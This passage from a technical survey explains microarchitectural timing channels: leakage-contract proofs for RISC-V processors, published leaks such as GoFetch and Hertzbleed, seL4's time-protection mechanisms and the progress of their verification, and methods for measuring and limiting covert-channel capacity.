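- In September, Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, described an attack on just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program is running. Browsers and operating-system kernels both use them.
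- In November, The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reported that Google's customers had to patch their operating systems and restart their virtual machines.

These findings make it hard to believe that the list of known leaks is nearly complete. They did not refute any proof that a chip satisfies its contract, because nobody had published such a proof for these chips.

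### Proving it for open designs

Open-source processors allow proof instead of testing. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*, presented the tool LeaVe and used it for the first contract proofs of processor designs detailed enough to manufacture. LeaVe analyses two copies of the processor whose contract traces agree. It starts with a large set of candidate facts, such as "this register is the same in both copies", and discards any that a step of the processor can make false. If the remaining facts imply that both copies finish their instructions at the same times, the design satisfies the contract.

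All three processors use RISC-V. The table gives the strongest contract that LeaVe proved for each version:

| Processor | What the contract exposes | Proof time |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two versions | Instructions executed | 7 and 11 minutes |
| Sodor | Instructions and branch outcomes | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default | The same, plus division by zero and whether addresses are aligned | 25 hours |
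| Ibex with a one-line cache | The same as Sodor, plus division by zero and full memory addresses | 23 hours |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | The same as default Ibex, plus the numbers multiplied | 22 hours |

Each added feature weakens the contract and makes the programmer's task harder. The proofs assume that the processor computes correct results, and they leave out interrupts, exceptions and privileged instructions, all of which an operating-system kernel needs.

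LeaVe needs a person to propose the contract. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaSyn, which finds one automatically. LeaSyn proposes a contract that accounts for the leaks seen in simulated tests, searches for a leak the contract misses, and repeats until LeaVe can prove that the contract holds. This took less than 48 hours for each of six versions of the same three processors. An earlier method that relied only on tests produced no sound contract for Ibex, even with about two million test cases.

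LeaSyn does not handle speculative leaks, and it can only combine the kinds of leak that its users have described in advance. Ibex with a cache leaks whether two successive reads use the same address. That was not among the kinds described, so LeaSyn had to treat every address that a program reads as leaked.

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives the most complete proof so far, covering both the results and the timing of a four-stage processor with branch prediction, interrupts and input/output. The proof compares the processor with a *shadow* copy that contains dummy data and receives only the facts that the contract exposes, such as which way a branch went or whether a number in a multiplication was zero. It shows that the two have exactly the same timing, so the real processor's timing can't depend on anything else.

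Interrupts required more care because the specification does not fix exactly when the processor responds to one. A chip that responded immediately only when a secret bit was 1 would satisfy an ordinary refinement proof and still leak the bit, just like the function that returned a secret as its "random" number. Granite's specification lets designers choose any timing for interrupts, as long as the timing depends only on public information.

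The proof also exposed a leak missing from the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address held in a configuration register, so the jump can reveal what a program wrote there. The usual constant-time rules do not include this leak, and earlier work that verified constant-time software for RISC-V had missed it. Lau and colleagues had to add it to the contract before they could finish their proof.

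They then proved a small analyser correct and ran it on the compiled machine code of Salsa20, an encryption program. The combined theorem states that this program's cycle-by-cycle timing on this processor does not depend on the key or the message. Readers do not have to trust the compiler, because the analyser checks its output. The contract does not have to be trusted either, because it is now only a step inside the proof. The theorem assumes that memory response time depends on addresses but not on data, and the team did not verify any cache.

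These processors are far simpler than those in phones and servers. Reineke writes that current methods do not scale to complex commercial designs, and that even the manufacturers probably could not apply them. The tool VeloCT works on BOOM, a complex out-of-order RISC-V processor, but it only produces a list of instructions that are safe to use with secrets. The list excludes branches and memory accesses even when their inputs are public.

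### Leaks that the models had left out

Software proofs often assume a contract that nobody has checked against the chip. HACL*'s proofs, for example, assume that multiplication always takes the same time, but Lau and colleagues note that on some Arm and older x86 processors it does not.

Manufacturers have begun to specify some timing behaviour. Arm's Data-Independent Timing and Intel's Data Operand Independent Timing are modes that a program or operating system can switch on so that the listed instructions take the same time whatever data they process. RISC-V's Zkt and Zvkt extensions provide a similar guarantee without a mode. Under the Intel and RISC-V guarantees, timing may still depend on addresses, on constants written into the instruction and on how the instruction is encoded. None of these guarantees excludes differences caused by speculation, and Reineke regards the problem of expressing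 them precisely as leakage contracts as unsolved.

GoFetch, disclosed in 2024, showed why such promises matter. A *prefetcher* loads data into the cache before a program asks for it, usually by extending a pattern in the addresses the program has used. In Apple's M-series chips, one prefetcher also examined the data itself. If a value looked like an address, the prefetcher might load whatever was stored there. A secret could therefore affect the cache even though the program never used it as an address, and the researchers recovered keys from constant-time cryptographic code. Proofs about such code can be valid, but the chip does not satisfy the contract they assume. Switching on Arm's timing mode disables this prefetcher on the M3 but not on the M1 or M2.

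Hertzbleed, disclosed in 2022, showed that the models omitted something an observer can measure. Processors lower their clock frequency when they approach a limit on power or heat, and the power an instruction uses depends partly on its data. A program may therefore take the same number of cycles for every secret but a different number of seconds. If it needs 3 billion cycles, it takes 1 second at 3 gigahertz and about 1.03 seconds at 2.9. A proof about cycle counts, such as Granite's, cannot exclude this leak. The definition of a contract can include it if H contains power use or elapsed time, but someone has to think of the effect first. Researchers have proved a contract about power consumption for Ibex.

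Some physical effects also change results. In some memory chips, reading the same rows often enough disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to write. The instruction set has no transition in which reading one address changes the data at another, so after such a flip a functional correctness theorem no longer describes the machine. Leakage contracts do not cover this effect either, because their traces come from an execution that follows the instruction set.

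## How far has the proof of time protection in seL4 got?

A leakage contract helps programmers who write constant-time code, but it doesn't stop a program from leaking on purpose. With *time protection*, the operating system prevents one domain's activity from affecting the timing another domain observes, whatever programs the domains contain. Researchers have built time protection into experimental versions of seL4 and measured how well it works. They have also proved that it closes microarchitectural timing channels if the kernel and the hardware each meet certain conditions. As of July 2026, they had not proved that seL4 meets the conditions for the kernel.

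### Divide it or reset it

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) attribute these channels to programs competing for the same hardware. The operating system therefore has two options for each piece of shared hardware state. It can divide the state between domains or reset it to a fixed condition before the next domain runs.

Caches shared by several cores have to be divided between domains, because resetting them does not help when two domains use them at the same time. The operating system cannot divide the state inside a core, such as its first-level caches and branch predictor, so the kernel has to reset it. Neither method works when a processor runs two programs on one core simultaneously (*hyperthreading*), so the designer must switch this feature off or give both hardware threads to the same domain.

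To divide a cache, the kernel uses *cache colouring*. Operating systems hand out memory in *pages*, usually of 4 kibibytes. In a large cache, the address of a page determines which region of the cache can hold its data, and that region is the page's *colour*. The number of colours is

cache size ÷ (associativity × page size),

where associativity is the number of places in which the cache could put any given piece of data. One of the test machines had an Intel Haswell processor, with a second-level cache of 256 kibibytes and an associativity of 8. It therefore has 256 ÷ (8 × 4) = 8 colours, and two domains could have four each. The first-level data cache holds 32 kibibytes, also with an associativity of 8, which gives 32 ÷ (8 × 4) = 1 colour and nothing to divide.

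Colouring suits seL4 because user programs supply the memory for most of the kernel's records about them. If a domain's memory has its own colours, so do those records. But domains can no longer share pages, even to keep a single copy of a read-only library.

### A kernel for each domain

Colouring only user memory leaves the kernel's code in a shared part of the cache. Ge and colleagues gave two programs separate colours, and one could still signal to the other through its choice of system calls, because different calls brought different kernel code into the cache. The channel carried about 395 bits a second.

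*Kernel cloning* closed this channel. A new operation copies the kernel's code, its stack and nearly all its global data into memory of a domain's own cache colours, and that copy handles all the domain's system calls. The first user program sets the number of copies, so the kernel needs no built-in list of domains. The copies still share a few items, including the scheduler's queue heads and the interrupt table.

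Each interrupt also belongs to one copy of the kernel and stays masked while another domain runs. Otherwise, a domain could set a timer to go off during another domain's turn and noticeably shorten that turn.

### Flushing and padding

Whenever the processor switches from one domain to another, the kernel *flushes* the on-core state, clearing anything the previous domain left there. The Arm test machine had instructions for this. The Intel machine had no instruction that flushed only the first-level caches, so the kernel filled the data cache by reading a block of memory of the same size, and the instruction cache by following a long chain of jumps. This method depends on how the processor chooses what to replace in a cache, and Intel does not document that.

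The duration of a flush can itself leak information. A cache must write changed data back to memory before discarding it, so a flush takes longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data. The kernel therefore *pads* the domain switch by waiting until a fixed time after the timer interrupt that started the switch.

Suppose the domain High holds a secret bit and the domain Low runs next. The invented times below are in microseconds after the timer interrupt is due:

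| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High's last system call finishes | 2 | 12 |
| Switch and flush finish | 9 | 37 |
| Low starts, without padding | 9 | 37 |
| Low starts, padded to 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Low starts, padded to 30 | 30 | 37 |

Without padding, Low can read the secret from a clock. If the longest possible system call takes 20 microseconds and the longest switch takes 35, padding to 55 hides every difference in timing. Padding to only 30 would still leak the secret, because the switch overruns that time when the secret is 1. The method therefore works only if the designer's bound on the worst case is correct, and the current version of seL4 has no valid bound on its execution time.

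### What it cost and what still leaked

Ge and colleagues measured each channel by its *mutual information*, the average number of bits that a receiver with unlimited computing power could learn from each symbol sent. Noise makes the estimate slightly positive even if nothing leaks. The researchers therefore shuffled their data to break any link between symbols and timings, and calculated the highest value that chance alone would plausibly produce. The results below are in thousandths of a bit:

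| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intel, translation lookaside buffer | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Arm, first-level data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Arm, second-level cache | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Time protection's one clear failure was a leak through Intel's second-level cache. Ge and colleagues attributed the leak to the prefetcher, which keeps its own record of earlier accesses. When they switched off the data prefetcher, the leak fell to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the 4.1 thousandths that chance could explain.

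Padding worked on both machines. On the Arm machine, the time between a program's turns had carried 1.4 bits per symbol. After the researchers padded each switch to 62.5 microseconds, they found no evidence of a leak. Colouring also defeated a known attack in which a program on one core recovered an encryption key from another core.

The mechanisms add little overhead. Leaving a domain took about 30 microseconds before padding, compared with less than two on ordinary seL4 and 271 to 414 if the kernel flushed every cache. If domains switch every 10 milliseconds, this takes 0.3% of the time. With half the cache, most of the benchmark programs ran less than 2% slower on the Intel machine and less than 1% slower on the Arm one, where the worst case was 6.5%. Some programs ran faster when they shared a core with a program attacking the caches, because the attacker could no longer push out their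 data. Passing messages between programs became 13 to 15% slower on Arm and hardly changed on Intel.

These results cover only known channels on two machines, and as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, sampled data can never prove that a leak does not exist. Sison writes in a 2026 summary of this work that the Intel and Arm platforms had no way to flush many parts of the on-core state, and in some cases no way to switch off the corresponding feature. No change to the kernel could close those channels.

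### An instruction that resets the core

Wistoff and colleagues at ETH Zurich, working with the seL4 group, added the missing operation to CVA6, the open RISC-V processor that researchers are also using for seL4's new timing analysis. The new instruction, `fence.t`, resets all the on-core state that the instruction set does not describe, then waits until a specified minimum time has passed. According to Buckley and colleagues, it needs 0.4% more silicon and takes no longer than the flush of the first-level data cache that a switch requires anyway. Wistoff and colleagues found that `fence.t` closed every known microarchitectural timing channel on their processor.

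Buckley and colleagues ported time protection to this processor and repeated the test of the shared kernel. The measured leak was 9.6 thousandths of a bit per symbol when both domains shared a kernel. Giving each domain its own kernel reduced it to 0.1 thousandths, which was also the limit for what chance alone would produce.

CVA6 is simple compared with the processors in laptops and servers. In 2024 Wistoff, Heiser and Benini presented `fence.t.s`, a version of `fence.t` for high-performance processors that execute instructions out of order. According to the *Time Protection* project page of Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 research group at the University of New South Wales, a RISC-V task group is considering whether to add `fence.t` to the official instruction set. The German company PlanV is to verify the instruction's hardware implementation.

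The newest addition is a last-level cache on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform based on CVA6. The kernel can choose the size of each cache partition and flush one without disturbing the others. Colouring, by contrast, produces regions of equal size in fixed positions, so a domain may get much more or much less cache than it needs.

### Why a proof seemed infeasible

seL4's developers at first thought it infeasible to prove that the kernel had no timing channels. Ge and colleagues still wrote in 2018 that such proofs were beyond current methods for any non-trivial system. A direct proof would have to predict how long each operation takes. Even if manufacturers disclosed their designs, an exact model of a processor would be too complex to reason about.

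In 2019 Heiser, Klein and Murray proposed a way round this. If the kernel divides or resets all shared state, a verifier does not need to know how long anything takes, only which state each domain can affect. The 2013 information-flow proof had already answered a similar question for registers and memory. A processor with the `fence.t` instruction then made it possible for the kernel to reset everything on the core.

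Buckley and colleagues found that the step from stored state to time was harder than it looked. A cache's contents depend on the order of accesses as well as their addresses, and nobody knows the exact order because both the compiler and the processor may rearrange accesses. The specification therefore has to leave the order open, and an implementation's choice could then reveal a secret, as it could with the "random" number function. The 2013 proof removed such choices from the specification, but that is impossible here because the missing details belong to the hardware.

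### The set of touched addresses

Buckley and colleagues replaced the unknown sequence with the *touched-address set* (TA), which contains every address the kernel might access while it runs on behalf of a domain. The set may be larger than necessary. For example, if the kernel reads one entry of a table, the set can include the whole table.

For a domain d, let P(d) be the physical addresses in d's partition, which are those with d's colours. The central condition is that whenever d is running,

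physical addresses of TA ⊆ P(d).

Suppose Low's partition contains addresses 0 to 99 and High's contains 100 to 199. During one of High's system calls, the kernel reads an object at address 120 and one entry of a table at 130 to 139. The touched-address set is {120, 130, …, 139}, which lies inside High's partition. The order and number of the kernel's reads within this set don't affect Low's part of the cache. If the set also contained address 50, the condition would fail, even if the kernel never used that address.

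The proof then has to cover every sequence of reads, writes and flushes that stays within the set. The researchers represent these sequences with an unspecified function that picks one. They assume only that the sequence stays within the set and that the choice depends only on hardware state the running domain is allowed to observe. Without the second assumption, the hardware could order High's accesses according to one of Low's secrets, and High could learn the secret from the effect on its own cache.

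This is why the result should survive refinement. The C code, the compiler and the processor between them settle on one sequence, but the proof already covers all of them. What remains to be checked at each lower level is that the code touches no new addresses:

TA of the C code ⊆ TA of the abstract specification ⊆ P(d).

The researchers planned to get this check from seL4's refinement proofs, which already have to show that the specification never fails. They made the model fail whenever the kernel accesses an address outside the set, so a completed refinement proof would also show that the set includes every address the kernel accesses.

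### The theorem

To avoid rewriting the whole specification of seL4, Buckley and colleagues put the hardware state in a separate model beside it. This model consists of state that the kernel can flush, state that it can partition, and a clock. It specifies which parts of the caches a read may change, but not how the read changes them. It also does not represent a spy measuring anything. It is enough to prove that the hardware state a spy could observe contains no secret while the spy is running.

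The argument compares two runs that differ only in High's secret. The table shows which parts of the hardware state can differ between them:

| | On-core state | High's cache partition | Low's cache partition | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before High runs | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| After High runs | May differ | May differ | Same | May differ |
| After the flush | Same | May differ | Same | May differ |
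| After padding | Same | May differ | Same | Same |

When Low starts, the only remaining difference is in a partition that Low can't observe. The condition on touched addresses keeps Low's partition the same throughout.

Buckley and colleagues proved the general result in Isabelle/HOL. It has this form:

- **If** a kernel keeps its domains' secrets in the ordinary model, with equal touched-address sets for a domain in any two runs that look the same to it,
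- **and** every operation keeps the set inside the running domain's partition,
- **and** every switch between domains flushes and pads correctly,
- **then** the kernel also keeps those secrets in the model with caches and a clock.

The theorem is not specific to seL4, so developers of other kernels could use it too. It applies to a particular kernel only once somebody has proved that the kernel meets its conditions.

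The theorem also depends on a contract with the hardware. Unlike a leakage contract, it lists what the kernel must be able to divide or erase:

- An instruction resets all on-core state, and the time it takes depends only on that state.
- The kernel can partition the caches outside the core, and the time they take to supply data from an address depends only on addresses that compete for the same space.
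- The kernel can wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt.
- Flushes, and any system call or interrupt that begins just before the timer interrupt, have a known worst-case duration.

Work on the proof improved the kernel even before the proof was finished. Ge and colleagues had tried to make the remaining shared kernel data safe by loading all of it into the cache at every switch, so that its state would always be the same. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary reads can guarantee this without exact knowledge of how the cache replaces its contents. They found a simpler solution for seL4's domain scheduler, which runs domains in a fixed order. Almost all the shared data can be divided between the kernels, and the rest is little more than a link to the next domain, which every switch reads in the same way. They also found that the kernel did not need to copy its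 stack at each switch, because the stack's contents are always the same at that point.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers one core without hyperthreading, so it does not apply to a cloud server that runs different customers' programs at the same time. Ge and colleagues had tested time protection for that case too.

The proof does not cover channels that use the limited capacity of the connections between cores and memory, or channels that use state outside the processor chip, such as the state of memory controllers. It also does not cover physical effects such as heat and power use.

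A program that takes longer to answer when its secret is larger still leaks information about the secret through its response time. The kernel can't be expected to prevent this, and constant-time programming is still the remedy.

The strictest limit is that the theorem's application to seL4 assumes complete isolation, meaning that no domain may send anything to any other. The 2013 proof allowed one-way communication through notifications and shared memory, but it ignored time. Most useful systems need some communication, so designers currently have to choose between a policy that allows it and the one that researchers are trying to verify with time included.

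### The first attempt to connect it to seL4

seL4's proofs run to well over a million lines, and their developers wrote them without timing in mind. In 2023 Buckley and colleagues were adding the touched-address set to the abstract specification as *ghost state*, which exists only in the model and has no effect on the real kernel. Each time the specification fetched an object, it would first add the object's address to the set.

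This small addition broke many proofs, because hundreds of lemmas rely on memory reads leaving the state unchanged, and every read now changed the state by adding to the set. The researchers wrote tools to repair such lemmas automatically, but had made little progress on the refinement proofs when their Australian research grant ran out and the project stopped. It restarted in 2025 with money from Cyberagentur, a German government agency for cybersecurity research.

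Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, counted more than 685 broken places that still needed repair under the old plan. The plan also had a problem in principle, because the argument works only if the set of touched addresses stays the same or shrinks between the abstract specification and the C code. The set would tend to grow, since the specification does not fix the layout of data in memory and the code therefore touches addresses that the specification does not mention.

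### Checking a fixed boundary instead

The new plan replaces the running record with the running domain's whole partition, which is the largest set the theorem permits. The partition does not change as the kernel runs, so reading an object no longer changes the model's state. The researchers must now prove that the kernel never follows a reference out of the partition.

Two theses from November 2025 developed the halves of this argument. In *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs*, Nair (2025) formulated an invariant for the abstract specification, which is a property that stays true throughout execution. Under this invariant, every kernel object that a domain can reach refers only to memory that the domain can reach. For example, if a thread's record points to a table of capabilities and the table points to another object, all three must be in the same partition. The kernel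 therefore stays in that partition however many of these references it follows. Nair proved that a sample of the specification's operations preserve the invariant.

In *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) worked on the C code, whose formal version already checks that a pointer is valid every time it is used. Liang added a check that the address belongs to the running domain's partition, and showed that this check never fails in a small part of the kernel that looks up and updates capabilities. The proof assumes that the corresponding checks hold in the executable specification. Nair's invariant is eventually meant to justify that assumption.

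Liang's method also assumes a function that maps every address to its partition. In a real system, the first user program decides how to distribute the colours, so the verifiers have to derive this function from the capabilities the program hands out. The thesis left open how to do that in the abstract specification and carry the result down to the C code.

With this change of plan, the researchers can no longer prove the whole property for the abstract specification and use refinement to extend it to the code, as they did for seL4's earlier security properties. They have to prove time protection for the C code directly, although they can use invariants proved at more abstract levels.

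### The position in 2026

In slides from June and July 2026, Sison reports that the abstract specification is connected to the general theorem except for the invariant, whose proof is in progress. Refinement comes next. The table combines this with the theses and the project page:

| Part of the work | Position by summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| General theorem | Proved |
| Connection to seL4's abstract specification | Complete apart from the invariant |
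| Invariant for the abstract specification | Proof in progress |
| Checks in the C code | Shown for a small part of the kernel |
| Communication between domains | Implementation in progress, proof still to come |
| Hardware implementation of `fence.t` | Verification planned |
| More than one core | Outside the theorem |

A finished proof of the first four parts would be the first proof that an operating-system kernel prevents microarchitectural timing channels. It would apply to the C code of a version of seL4 with fully isolated domains, running on one RISC-V core, provided the hardware meets the contract. Liang leaves the compiled binary out of scope. The designer would also need a safe padding time, which depends on the unfinished execution-time analysis.

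The remaining work on the isolated case looks more like a large engineering task than a search for a new idea. Nair and Liang tested the methods on real parts of the kernel, and Liang argues that the methods will scale to the rest. But the 2023 plan also looked workable until the attempt to fit it into the existing proofs, so the sample proofs are only moderate evidence that the rest will go smoothly.

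### Sending messages without a reply channel

Communication between domains needs new mechanisms as well as new proofs. Suppose a sensor domain may send data to a logging domain, but the logger must not be able to send anything back. They share a page of memory that the sensor writes and the logger only reads. The logger's reads can still leak information back by changing what is in the cache. The sensor may then find the page slower to access than expected and learn something about what the logger did.

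Sison describes three remedies that use only cache colouring, which Varun Sethu evaluated in another 2025 thesis. Copying the data between separate pages is slow. Reserving colours for shared memory wastes cache space. Loading the shared data into the cache at each switch still leaks information, and nobody could verify it without a model of the cache's replacement rules. The team is therefore building communication on Cheshire's partitionable cache, which can flush just the shared part. They are also padding that flush, because its duration could leak information too.

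Notifications, seL4's simplest one-way signals, have a similar fault. To deliver one, the kernel has to access the receiver's memory, and the time this takes depends on the receiver's part of the cache. Buckley and colleagues point out that padding the call would not be enough. The kernel touches different addresses depending on whether the receiver is waiting, and the sender can observe traces of those accesses in the on-core caches as soon as the call returns. They expect time-protected notifications to need a separate system call, so that ordinary ones can stay fast.

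The proof will need a more detailed policy for what information may flow where. The policies in the 2013 theorem specified only whether one domain could affect another. A one-way channel with time protection needs a policy that lets the sensor affect only one page and the corresponding part of the cache, and only at certain moments. Sison, Buckley and colleagues published a general framework in 2023 that can express such policies, but they have not yet applied it to communication in seL4.

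### More than one core

Solving the multicore problem partly means waiting for other proofs. The company Proofcraft is still verifying seL4 itself on several cores. That project also has to establish which memory the kernel touches, and Nair expects Proofcraft's treatment of the C code to save the time-protection team a good deal of work.

Proofcraft's result would not supply the missing hardware. Programs on different cores use the connection to memory at the same time, so a kernel can't flush it between users. Ge and colleagues judged that current hardware probably could not prevent deliberate signalling through this connection. Intel's processors could limit how much memory traffic a core generates, but only approximately. For confinement, Ge and colleagues therefore let only one domain run at a time, across all cores. Under this rule, some cores sit idle unless the running domain has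 enough work for all of them.

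## Can a leak be limited when it cannot be closed?

No kernel can yet close the channel through a shared connection to memory without leaving cores idle. Designers of secure systems were already struggling with such channels in the 1980s. When they could not close a channel, they measured it and kept its rate so low that the leak would do little harm.

A channel's *capacity* is the highest average rate at which it can reliably carry information, however cleverly the sender and receiver encode their messages. For a channel without noise, Gligor defines capacity by counting. If N(t) is the number of different messages that a sender can transmit in time t, then

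C = lim log₂ N(t) ÷ t, as t grows without limit.

A sender who chooses between two signals 50 times a second can send any of 2⁵⁰ messages in one second, so the channel's capacity is 50 bits per second.

Noise lowers this figure. Suppose the sender transmits r two-valued signals a second and the receiver misreads each one, independently, with probability p. The capacity is then

C = r(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

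If r is 100 and the receiver misreads one signal in ten, H(p) is 0.469 and the capacity is 53 bits per second. To bring the capacity below one bit per second, a defender would have to corrupt about 45% of the signals, which is close to the 50% at which they carry no information. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) similarly concludes that random noise can reduce the capacity of a timing channel by a factor of ten or so, but that a larger reduction takes so much noise that the whole system slows down badly.

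### What a limit protects

The US Department of Defense (1985) published thresholds for covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. It classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, since many slow channels were built deep into a system's design and would be costly to remove. It also said that, where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that might carry more than one bit in ten seconds.

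These figures were guidelines, and Millen points out that they were never requirements. What they protect depends on the size of the secret:

| Rate of leak | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a one-gigabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 2.5 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | About 250 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | About 2,500 years |

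A rate limit can therefore protect a large secret, such as the weights of an AI model, far better than it protects a key. It offers no protection if the secret is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Gligor gives a measured example from Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix. One program could signal to another by filling the system's table of file records, which the other could detect. On an IBM PS/2, changing the table took 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading the result took 12.1, and the two switches between programs took 6 in total. Each bit therefore took 21.15 milliseconds, which gives about 47 bits per second. This rate falls between those considered acceptable and those considered high.

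The calculation assumes that nothing else is running. Other programs can slow such a channel by up to about 75%, but a defender can't count on them to be running. But evaluators did not have to add channels together under the criteria. Ten channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second all fall below the threshold, yet programs that use them in parallel could leak nine bits per second.

### Blurring the clocks

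A program needs a clock to use a timing channel, so one defence is to give it only imprecise clocks. Hu developed this defence, called *fuzzy time*, for the VAX security kernel, which Digital Equipment Corporation designed to meet the highest class of the US criteria. The system's processors shared one connection to memory. A program on one processor could slow the other processors' requests by flooding the connection with its own, and this channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

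Gray describes how fuzzy time works in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*. The kernel holds back all events that could serve as a clock, such as timer interrupts or the arrival of disk data. It delivers them together at the next tick of a clock that ticks at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. This limits a receiver to about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. Each processor has its own random clock, so the sender also can't tell when the receiver is taking a reading.

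Digital's engineers wrote two programs to exploit the channel and measured less than ten bits per second. Fuzzy time used 5 to 6% of processor time in their benchmarks. Gray notes that they did not report its effect on response times, although the kernel delays every disk request and reply. Programs also lose access to accurate time, which may rule out fuzzy time for real-time systems.

The rate measured from a working exploit is only a lower bound on the channel's capacity, as Gray explains, so a better pair of programs might exceed ten bits per second. Hu thought that calculating the true capacity was intractable, and Gray's attempts failed. Even for a tenth of a second, the calculation involves 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of signals. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a fuzzy-time system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, five times the limit that Digital had reported for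 the memory connection.

Gray proposed a defence that is easier to analyse. The hardware switches at random between a secure mode and an insecure one. The designer chooses how often it uses each, and using only the secure mode closes the channel. Programs keep accurate clocks, and the designer can calculate exactly how much performance the system loses for each reduction in the channel's capacity.

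### Removing the clocks

On a machine with several cores, a program can make its own clock by having one thread count in a loop while another reads the count, so blurring the official clocks is not enough. Aviram, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds*, therefore proposed that cloud providers make all customers' programs *deterministic*, so that a program's results depend only on its explicit inputs and never on how fast anything ran.

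They built a prototype operating system, Determinator, to enforce this. Each process has one thread and its own memory. A parent process can wait for a particular child to finish, but it can't check which child finished first, because the answer would depend on speed. Threads that appear to share memory really work on separate copies, which the system merges at fixed points. If one thread executes x = y while another executes y = x, x and y always swap values. On an ordinary system, the result would depend on which thread ran first.

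A program may still run slower because of what another customer is doing, but it can't detect the slowdown. Only the job's total running time is visible from outside, and the provider can make that less precise by releasing results at fixed intervals. If a job can take up to an hour and the provider releases results only on the minute, there are 60 possible release times, so the timing reveals at most log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits per job. With releases every millisecond, the limit would be about 22 bits.

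Unlike complete partitioning, this approach lets customers share all the hardware, and it covers internal timing channels that nobody has discovered. However, it assumes that the processor's instructions are deterministic. Large parallel tasks whose threads rarely interact, such as sorting or multiplying matrices, ran about as fast on Determinator as on Linux. Tasks whose threads had to synchronise often ran more slowly.

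The greater drawback is that programs can do less. Determinator had no network connection or permanent storage, and it took jobs only from its console. Aviram and colleagues suggested that a gateway could turn each web request into a separate job with a time stamp, but they had not built one. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny attackers access to real time except in extremely constrained settings.

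### Releasing results on a schedule

A program that serves outside users can't stop them from timing its outputs. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a defence called a *mitigator*, which sits between a program and its users and controls when each output leaves. The mitigator predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them on that schedule. It holds any output that is ready early, and switches to a slower schedule if an output is late.

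Suppose the mitigator starts with one release per second and doubles the interval whenever no output is ready at a scheduled release. The program finishes its first three outputs after 0.4, 1.7 and 3.6 seconds. The first two leave at 1 and 2 seconds. Nothing is ready at 3 seconds, so the interval becomes two seconds and the third output leaves at 5. An observer learns that the third output wasn't ready at 3 seconds, but can't tell whether it was ready after 3.6 seconds or 4.9.

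An observer who knows the rule can work out every release time in advance, apart from the failures. The leak therefore can't exceed the information needed to list when the failures happened. Let n be the running time divided by the first interval. By the time of the mth failure, at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1 of the original intervals have passed, so m can't be more than log₂(n + 1). Each possible failure happened at one of at most n moments or not at all, which allows at most (n + 1)ᵐ patterns. The total leak is the logarithm of that number, so

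leak ≤ (log₂(n + 1))² bits.

For a first interval of one second, this gives:

| Running time | Most that one bit per second can leak | Bound for the doubling schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 bits | 140 bits |
| 1 day | 86,400 bits | 269 bits |
| 1 year | 31.5 million bits | 621 bits |

The bound grows very slowly, but after about 18 hours it exceeds the length of a 256-bit key. A more careful count that allows for the longer gaps between later releases roughly halves the figures for a day and a year.

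The bound covers delays from any cause, including caches and faults that nobody has found, because all of them can affect the observer only through a missed release. It depends on four assumptions:

- The observer sees only what passes through the mitigator, and does not share a cache with the program.
- The mitigator itself releases outputs exactly on time.
- The rule for changing the schedule uses only information that the observer already has.
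- Some other mechanism controls what the outputs contain.

Programs with irregular running times are slowed the most. After ten failures, the example schedule would allow one output every 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Designers can choose rules that slow the program less but leak more. Askarov and colleagues show that mitigators can keep the leak within any given bound, but doing so reduces performance.

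Later work combined mitigators with other defences. In *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (2012), Zhang, Askarov and Myers designed a programming language in which any program that passes the type checker provably leaks only a bounded amount through external timing. They stated their assumptions about the hardware formally, several years before researchers proposed leakage contracts. In *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015), Wu and Ford gave cloud programs a deterministic view of time and used mitigators to pace the programs' communication with the outside.

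### Measurements on six processors

Cock and colleagues tested how well such defences worked on seL4. They collected about 2,000 hours of observations in a year, mostly to measure how fast one program could signal to another through the cache on a shared core.

The two defences were cache colouring and *instruction-based scheduling*. Instruction-based scheduling makes the kernel switch programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so that a program can't use the switches as a clock. It took 18 changed lines of code on Arm and added no running time. However, it works only if the program has no other clock, so it doesn't work for anything connected to a network.

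The table gives the measured rates in bits per second:

| Processor | Released | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 (Arm) | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550 (Intel) | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
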